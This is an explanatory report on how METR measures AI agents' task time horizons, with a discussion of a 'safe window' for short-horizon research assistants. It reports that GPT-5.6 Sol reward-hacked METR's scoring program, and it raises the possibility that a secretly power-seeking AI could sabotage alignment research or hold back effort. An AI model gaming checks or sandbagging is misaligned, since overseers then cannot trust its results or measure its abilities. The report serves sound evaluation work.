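# AI task time horizons: how they are measured, how fast they grow, and how long a safe window for research assistants might last

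## What a time horizon measures and why it bears on research help

A time horizon measures an AI agent's capability in units of human working time. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps without a person directing each one. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The usual rates are 50% and 80%, which give the "50% horizon" and "80% horizon". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements and has found that the horizons of the leading models grow exponentially.

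A bookkeeper might take two minutes to find one figure in a folder of invoices, an hour to reconcile a month of bank statements, and two days to draw up the annual accounts. Someone records how long she takes on each of a few hundred jobs like these, then gives the same jobs to an agent. The agent gets nearly all of the two-minute jobs right, about half of the one-hour jobs and hardly any of the two-day ones, so its 50% horizon on bookkeeping is one hour. The time the agent itself spends on a job, whether forty seconds or a whole night, doesn't affect the horizon.

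A 16-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds, at the stated rate, on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. The agent itself may finish in twenty minutes or run for three days, and people most often misread the number by confusing these two times. The number applies only to the kind of task used to test the agent, so the agent can't necessarily do everything a person gets done in 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review attributes the frequent misreadings of METR's chart to the complexity of its measures.

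A model can also complete some tasks longer than its time horizon and fail at some shorter ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, reported that the models of the time succeeded on almost every task that takes people less than four minutes and on fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. In between, the success rate fell gradually. The best model of that spring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could do some tasks that take experts hours, but it was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

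### What the tasks are, and why METR times them

In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, described some of the tasks to Filan. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a script of twenty or thirty lines to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. An engineer needs roughly eight hours for one of the longest tasks in the 2025 set, repairing a neural network whose embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled.

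Nearly all of this is work with software, data, machine learning or computer security. Rein told Filan that METR chose such tasks because the dangers it worries about most depend on these skills, AI developers put most of their effort into them, and a program can check the results. He accepted that it is legitimate to complain that these tasks make the models look more capable than they are, since models are worse at things their developers have not concentrated on.

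Most benchmarks compare AI systems by difficulty, using questions that fewer and fewer people can answer. By that measure, models already looked brilliant in 2025, when they could handle Olympiad mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, yet they often failed at tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. METR suggested that agents struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the knowledge needed for any single step. If so, the time a task takes a human is a useful measure because it roughly tracks the number of actions the task needs. Rein presented this only as an intuition.

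Filan objected to Rein that a measure based on how long competent people take can rate two tasks as equal when one seems harder. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation for those who know how, but most people would call the equation harder. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out because other benchmarks already cover it. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent knows. It is a better guide to how long a piece of work the agent can carry through coherently, which is what matters for judging whether an AI system could run a long project unsupervised.

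### Three versions of the idea

The word "horizon" originally had a different meaning in this debate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She wanted to estimate how much computation training such a system would take, and the answer depended largely on what counts as one piece of training data.

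She explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that her "effective horizon length" is how long a model must act in sequence before it gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. For a model that predicts the next word, this is an instant. For one that plays the strategy game StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute match. Evolution is at the far extreme, because an animal lives for years before the result (offspring or none) comes in. With longer horizons, each piece of feedback takes more computation, which is largely why her three central estimates ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 arithmetic operations. She expected horizons to lengthen as researchers took on more realistic work. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 looked about seven seconds ahead, while those that played StarCraft and Dota in 2020 looked five to ten minutes ahead.

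Cotra's horizon describes the training process, while Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applied the same unit to ability. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) proposes replacing the single threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts.

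On his scale, a 1-minute AGI can look up facts and answer questions about a short text. A 1-hour AGI can do most of the tasks in white-collar jobs. A 1-day AGI can run scientific experiments and review papers. A 1-month AGI can found a company, supervise large projects and make new discoveries. The scale therefore includes a range in which an AI can do capable laboratory work but can't carry out a weeks-long plan of its own.

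Ngo thought long tasks are much harder because staying coherent over time is difficult in itself, even for humans, and because a language model drifts further from anything in its training data the longer it works. He also cited Cotra's point that training on long tasks takes more computation and more real time, so developers can gather fewer examples. In the discussion below the post, he made a "very haphazard" guess that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would have put coherence over several days six to seven years away.

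Two objections in that discussion still matter. One commenter expected that training mostly on shorter tasks, with a little fine-tuning on longer ones, would be enough for models to do long tasks. If so, machines that are good only at short tasks will be around only briefly, but if long projects require long and expensive training, such machines could be around for years. The second objection was that tasks that take a person equally long can be very different. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor may both take a month, but the designer spends the time building up concepts that nobody had before. The commenter who raised this objection thought that language models would never manage this without new algorithms. Ngo granted that models would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected those abilities to arrive closer together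 than people would otherwise think.

METR turned this idea into a measurement in its March 2025 announcement, which acknowledges both Ngo and Cotra in a footnote. The measurement sets a lower bar, because a t-AGI has to outperform most experts on most kinds of mental work, while a METR horizon only requires an agent to complete a set share of tasks from a fixed collection, the task suite. An agent with a 50% horizon of one week is therefore not close to being a 1-week AGI. METR has since enlarged the suite, and its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, separates the original TH1.0 from its successor, TH1.1.

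### The safe window

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. One hope for getting enough of it done in time is to use short-horizon assistants, AI systems that do well on research tasks of minutes or hours but fail on projects of weeks or months. People could have these assistants run experiments, write code and check results, while handling the long-term planning themselves. The argument for their safety, which is open to dispute, is that an assistant that loses track of its work after a day also cannot pursue a months-long scheme against its supervisors.

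The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a related hope, which he calls "AI for AI safety", in a series of essays from 2025. He fears that AI labour could speed up the development of ever stronger AI while safety work still waits on a small number of slow humans, so he proposes using AI labour for safety as well. His milestone in *Can we safely automate alignment research* is an "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product"), meaning AI that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and probably much easier, and that it can then help with the remaining work.

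Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of causing a loss of human control would also be capable of expert-level alignment research, partly because a rogue system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, there will probably be some period before such a loss when somebody has AI good enough for the research. This argument only addresses the order of events, so the period could last three years or three weeks. It also covers only what the systems can do. Getting the work out of them safely is a separate problem, since an AI that was secretly seeking power might sabotage its research or hold back its best work.

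Carlsmith's milestone is well beyond what a short-horizon assistant can do. In his scheme, such assistants are among the weaker AIs that might help people reach it. They require less trust and can help earlier, though with smaller pieces of the work.

The safe window is the period in which AI assistants are useful enough to speed up alignment research but cannot yet do catastrophic harm on their own. It opens when the time horizon of the best models reaches the lower edge, where assistants become useful enough, and closes when it reaches the upper edge, where they become too dangerous. The window is shorter when the time horizon doubles faster or when fewer doublings separate the two edges.

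The drawing puts usefulness and danger on the same scale, but an agent may be much better at breaking into computers than at judging which research question deserves a year's work. Each kind of work would then need its own line. Systems could also become dangerous before they are of much help, in which case there would be no window.

METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. On its tasks, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish work that takes a person about a week, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the models did much worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed for them useful, and the models were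 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Getting from figures like these to a length for the window takes nine steps:

1. Measure the time horizon of a single model.
2. Choose the success rate at which to read it off, since an agent that fails every second time is a different sort of assistant from one that rarely fails.
3. Fit a doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles.
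4. Correct for the type of task, above all for judgment tasks, whose success nobody can check quickly or automatically.
5. Check the benchmark against real research work, where Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems manage far shorter tasks than the chart would lead one to expect.
6. Set the lower edge, by judging how much short tasks can add to alignment research.
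7. Set the upper edge, by judging whether a short horizon makes an assistant safe and up to what length.
8. Count the doublings between the two edges and multiply by the doubling time.
9. Allow for changes of pace, whether AI systems speed up their own development or developers slow it down.

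## Measuring one model's time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon by collecting tasks, timing skilled people on them, running the agent several times on each, and fitting a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. A different choice at any of these steps would change the measured horizon, sometimes by a lot.

### Collecting the tasks

The first suite, which METR described in its original paper and now calls TH1.0, has 170 tasks from three sets.

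Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) consists of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands for the computer) from four files named run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md. METR wrote this set to measure old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so their horizons could not have been measured without shorter tasks.

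HCAST contributes 97 tasks in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. In a typical task, the agent must work out from example files the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. This takes people 56 minutes. A much longer task, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write payment-processing code that matches transactions across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

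The remaining seven tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering that each take an expert about eight hours. One of them is repairing the neural network with scrambled embeddings.

METR requires a task to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A proper long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Without this rule, a long time horizon would not show that an agent can carry out a long plan, which is the ability that matters for the safe window.

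A program scores every task, and METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. The instructions contain nearly everything the agent needs to know. These choices make the test fair and repeatable, but also tidier than real work. METR itself lists several differences from real work, including that there are no other agents to work with or compete against, resources are rarely tightly limited, and mistakes have minor consequences. Critics have drawn most of their complaints about realism from this list.

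METR also found that success rates jump at the one-minute mark, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. This is probably because HCAST task times include the time a person needs to get familiar with the problem, while SWAA task times don't. Today's models have horizons far longer than a minute, so the jump mainly affects the horizons of models from before 2023.

### Timing the people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and calls them baseliners. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended a university in the world's top 100. They work in the same computing environment as the agent. METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. It pays them a bonus for finishing a task and another for finishing it faster than the other baseliners.

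A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. One very slow person therefore distorts the geometric mean less than the ordinary average.

METR's own staff timed each SWAA task three or four times. On RE-Bench, people had to get the best result they could instead of finishing as fast as possible, so METR rated every task at eight hours. To pass, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked on the task for seven to nine hours.

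The original paper drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The data were expensive to collect, but they contain few attempts per task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis from Berkeley, puts the typical number at about four.

On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, and METR leaves the failures out of the baseline time. If one expert solves a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR would record a three-hour task, although most of the experts couldn't solve it in that time. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so the horizon of any agent that solves them comes out too low. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking the failures into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

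For some tasks METR has no usable human time, often because nobody finished. It then relies on an expert's estimate, or on how long somebody took on the task while checking that it worked. METR did this for 21 tasks in the original suite. Nguyen and Fithian found that it did so for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, the enlarged suite of January 2026. The estimates are concentrated among the long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. The most quoted horizons, those of the strongest models, depend largely on these 31 tasks, whose timings are the least reliable.

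Nathan Witkin harshly criticizes the baselines in *Against the METR graph*. He accepts that METR has been open about its tasks being artificial, but says it has been less open about basing its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

METR's description of the baseliners addresses part of this criticism. External contractors with professional experience provided the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench, and METR's employees provided them only for the tasks that take seconds. The complaint about sample size remains, because four people per task is a small sample however skilled they are.

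METR also thinks its baseline times probably overstate how long experts need, because its contractors start each task without prior context. On some real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR therefore advises people to read a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. A laboratory deciding what to hand to an AI assistant should estimate how long the work would take such a person, rather than its most experienced engineer.

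Witkin's conclusion goes too far, because if all baseliners were too slow by a factor of two, every model's horizon would double but the rate of growth would stay the same. His criticism still applies to anyone who takes the hours literally, which is necessary for setting the edges of the safe window. An error of a factor of two moves the date at which a model crosses an edge by one doubling time.

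### Running and scoring the agent

A language model can't attempt these tasks without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools such as a command line and passes the results back to it. METR tries out scaffolds and settings on a small set of practice tasks. Then it runs the model with its scaffold on the real suite, about eight times per task in the original study and six times now. The roughly one thousand runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the software breaks or a task needs fixing, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

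METR scores each run as a success or failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. For example, if the task is to reduce a neural network's error, an agent that gets most of the way to the experts' result fails, the same as one that makes no progress. This affects the hardest tasks most, because that is where agents make partial progress.

The scaffold also has some effect on the measured time horizon. In January 2026 METR moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR compared five models on the same tasks in both. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and the older GPT-4o did worse in Inspect by more than chance would explain, and all the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

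Cheating has a far larger effect. A "reward hack" is a run in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by finding the answer the program checks against. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual searches to find such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide how to score them.

This worked well enough until June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 50% horizon came out at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the agent cheated. If such a run counts as a failure, the agent appears to fail tasks it might have solved honestly. If it counts as a success, the agent gets credit for work it didn't do. If METR discards the run, the estimate rests on the tasks where the agent didn't cheat, which may well be the easier ones. METR did not regard its June figures as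 robust.

The highest of these figures is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. No other choice in the procedure makes so much difference. The low figure is the sensible one for deciding how much work to hand to an assistant, because a faked result is no use to a researcher. But it would be a mistake to use that figure to judge whether the model is dangerous. An agent that gets around the scoring program has shown some skill at getting around checks, and it may have been able to do the task honestly.

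### Fitting the curve

METR now has a baseline time for every task and a record of the agent's successes and failures. It links them with a logistic curve, which slopes smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

- P(success) is the probability that the agent completes the task.
- t is the task's baseline time.
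- h is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β (beta) is the steepness, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.
- log2 is the logarithm to base 2, so log2 h − log2 t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon.

When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR knows t and the results of the runs, and uses a standard method, logistic regression, to find the values of h and β that fit them best.

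For example, METR's original paper estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These imply a steepness β of about 0.7, at which the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. With the 50% horizon rounded to one hour, Claude 3.7 Sonnet should complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, a third of two-hour tasks and a ninth of eight-hour tasks.

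Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building a 3×3 crossword and building a 5×5 one, and an agent that can do one can often do the others. To reduce the influence of similar tasks, METR weights each task before fitting by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of nine gets a weight of 1/3, so the family counts three times as much as a task on its own instead of nine times.

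Marcus objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which he calls a flawed premise. The data partly support METR. When METR averaged the success rates of all its models on each task, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation between tasks. A single model's success on a single task is much less predictable. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will manage a particular job, even one about as long as the horizon.

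The formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for the AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by refitting the data for 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty barely rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, and rises in nearly a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for an AI model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line.

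This flat stretch lies well below the horizons of current models, but there could be others. If two-day tasks are hardly harder for an agent than one-day tasks, a small improvement could extend its horizon across that whole range, and the window would close sooner than a steady trend suggests. There could equally be a steep stretch, where horizons would grow more slowly. The 228 tasks include too few long ones to tell, and Nguyen and Fithian recommend checking the shape of the relationship again as benchmarks add longer tasks.

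A small mistake in the fitting can change the results. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme. Too strong a penalty on β makes the curve too flat, and for a model that passes most of the suite, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% change is only about a third of a doubling, so it matters much less than the treatment of cheating.

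### The margin of error and the ceiling

METR calculates a confidence interval for the horizon by bootstrapping, which means resampling its own data to see how much the estimate varies. It picks task families at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as in the original data. It then picks tasks within each family, and runs within each task, in the same way. Then it fits the curve again and records the horizon. It repeats this process thousands of times (10,000 in the original paper), and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

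The interval shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had used different tasks of the same kind. It doesn't cover errors in the baseline times, which the calculation treats as exact. But it overstates the uncertainty about which of two models is better, because a suite with unusually easy two-hour tasks would raise all models' horizons together and leave their order much the same.

To measure an agent's time horizon accurately, the suite needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took contractors eight hours or less. They were long enough to measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, but far too short for models from a year later.

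METR's first remedy was TH1.1, released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, bringing the suite from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 others because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could cheat too easily. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with human baselines fell from six to five. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

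The new suite also changed the estimates. GPT-5's estimate rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to random noise in the runs. It had chosen the new tasks without strict selection rules and thought they probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so too few failures remained to show where its limit was. The interval is lopsided for the same reason, because the results make a horizon of two hours very unlikely but give little basis for choosing between 12 hours and 40. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who stressed that the measurement is "extremely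 noisy".

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The suite can still show that a model is very capable, but it can't precisely measure horizons beyond that length. This makes the safe window harder to date, because its upper edge probably lies among tasks that take days, weeks or months.

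Agents already seemed able to do more than the chart showed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff noted that in February 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and both jobs had unusually clear specifications. Still, the writer no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure what agents could do.

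### The tasks of November 2026 and the latest figures

By November 2026, METR had built a suite of longer tasks called TH2. The longest would take a person about 200 hours, or five working weeks, and Newsroom America reports that the update also includes more open-ended work. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of their account of TH2 that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

One reason is that few of the new tasks have formal human baselines, so their lengths are mostly estimates. Baselines are hard to get for long tasks. Four attempts at a single 200-hour task would take 800 hours, and baselining three such tasks would take nearly as much time as METR spent on all the baselines in its original paper. About half of the human attempts on the old HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, and the failure rate on a 200-hour task would probably be higher.

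Time estimates can be systematically biased. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software bugs with estimated repair times, the estimates were shorter than the times METR's contractors needed, especially for the easiest bugs. This made weak models look worse than they were and progress look faster than it was. Nobody knows whether the estimates for the new long tasks are biased in a similar direction, and bootstrapping can't detect such a bias.

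The table gives the main published 50% horizons. The first five come from January 2026, before the March correction, so those for the more recent models are probably somewhat too high.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | TH1.1 | METR |
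| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | TH1.1 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | TH1.1 | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range | TH1.1 | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours | depends on how cheating counts | TH1.1 | METR, June 2026 |
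| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | none reported | TH2 | Faisal |

The entry for GPT-6 Astra is the most recent and the weakest, because Faisal gives neither an exact number of hours nor an interval. If a working week means 40 hours, the estimate still falls inside the range METR gave for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months earlier.

The last row also uses different tasks from the others. Moving from TH1.0 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's estimate by more than half, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. TH2 is a bigger change, so part of the apparent jump from 16 hours to a week may come from the tasks rather than the models. Running the same models on both suites, as METR did in January, would test this.

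## Choosing the success rate

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On its older task suite, TH1.0, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both from the same runs. Someone deciding whether to give the model a four-hour job would be encouraged by the 50% horizon but not by the 80% horizon.

### One curve from 50% to 99%

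The calculation is easiest in odds. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, 80% means 4 to 1, 90% means 9 to 1 and 99% means 99 to 1. On METR's logistic curve, the odds fall by a fixed factor each time the task length doubles.

Between 27 and 289 minutes the task length doubles 3.42 times, while the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even. The steepness β is therefore ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41, and each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. The horizon at any success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

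t_p = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and ln is the natural logarithm. A research note by Alex Barry (METR, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that uses natural logarithms throughout, so the same steepness is 0.58 there.

To raise the success rate from 80% to 90%, the odds of success must rise from 4:1 to 9:1, which takes two more halvings of the task length. That gives a 90% horizon of about 7 minutes. Getting to 99% takes almost six further halvings, which gives a horizon of about 7 seconds.

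The 7-second horizon comes from the curve and has not been measured directly. TH1.0's tasks of that length are all single-step questions, which test hardly any of the work an agent does with tools. At a true success rate of 99%, an agent fails one run in a hundred, so a single badly written task could double the measured failure rate. Extending the curve to 99.9% gives a horizon of about a tenth of a second, which is less time than a person needs to read the question.

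METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are hard to design and to time people on. Even 95% is too high to measure with confidence, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper.

A 99% horizon may not exist. The logistic curve assumes that models almost never fail very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail easy ones. An agent that failed one in fifty trivial tasks, however short, would never reach 99%. People fail trivial tasks too, at a rate of between one in 200 and one in 100, according to research Barry mentions.

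The 80% horizon rests on far more data, but it is still uncertain. Barry altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is probably also too low, because it predates the March 2026 correction, which removed another cause of flat curves.

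Jonas Moss argues the opposite in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). In his statistical model, tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so an agent may succeed 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task but much less often on a one-hour task picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, he estimates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones. METR's figure on the newer suite was 42 minutes.

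Moss concluded that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold. In the comments on his post, people who work with METR replied that its curve already averages over all tasks of each length, including hard ones, and Moss withdrew his claim that METR measures only typical tasks. A statistician among them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. That mistake seems likely to explain much of the gap between Moss's estimates and METR's, but the 80% horizon of a single AI model could clearly be off by a factor of two either way.

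The success rate affects the speed of growth less than it affects the length of the horizon. In the data up to early 2025, 50% horizons doubled every 207 days and 80% horizons every 204 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, so they reached any given length two or more doublings later. For Opus 4.5, the gap is nearly elevenfold, or about three and a half doublings.

### Ord's half-life model

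Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of the task, counted in the time a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days. Solving the formula for t gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, a 90% horizon of 0.15h and a 99% horizon of 0.0145h. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent fails the whole task if it fails any one of them.

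The half-life model fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes compared with a predicted 19 minutes, but it didn't fit Opus 4.5. The table applies both curves to Opus 4.5.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 206 hours | 16 hours |
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
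| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The constant-risk model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's 27. Noise in the 50% horizon doesn't easily explain the gap. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says the true 50% horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5, but even 3.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 68 minutes under the model. Opus 4.5 apparently fails more short tasks and completes more long ones than a constant risk would predict.

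One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as the agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, κ, that equals 1 if the risk is constant and is lower if the risk falls. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. The human value would mean that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later.

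This persuaded Ord, who abandoned the constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. The wide gap between its 50% and 80% horizons had led him to expect a κ close to the human one, but its κ was similar to that of other models. He also noted that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does.

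Differences between tasks could also explain this pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. At one hour, its average success rate is 47%. If every task carried the same constant risk, that rate would imply less than 0.1% at ten hours. The actual average is 25%, because the agent still succeeds at half of the tasks with the longer half-life. The average curve flattens even though the risk within each task stays constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

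Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a single success curve can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they tend to agree if tasks differ a lot. The amount of agreement shows how much of the flattening comes from differences between tasks. Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models on TH1.0, the risk seemed to rise, though on TH1.1 this finding disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with timed human baselines.

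Zhao's result depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't test, including that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics and reviewed the proofs, which Zhao then checked. The result is a better reason not to be confident that risk falls than to believe that it rises.

Experiments that lengthen the same task avoid this difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on generated tasks of adjustable length. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models succeeded almost every time up to a critical length, after which their success rate collapsed. Ord's original idea holds up fairly well within one kind of task. Opus 4.5's flat curve is probably due more to the variety of METR's tasks and occasional failures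 on easy ones than to the agent becoming less likely to fail as it works.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess player's rating, with the agent as the opponent, instead of modelling the task as a chain. In the simplest version, the agent's chance of succeeding is h/(h + t), where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. That fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the half-life model does, but it still predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes for Opus 4.5.

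### Small errors in long chains

If long tasks are chains of steps, tiny differences in accuracy matter enormously. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work this out for an agent that gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake. It completes a chain of H steps with probability p^H, so the longest chain it completes at a success rate s is:

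H = ln(s) / ln(p)

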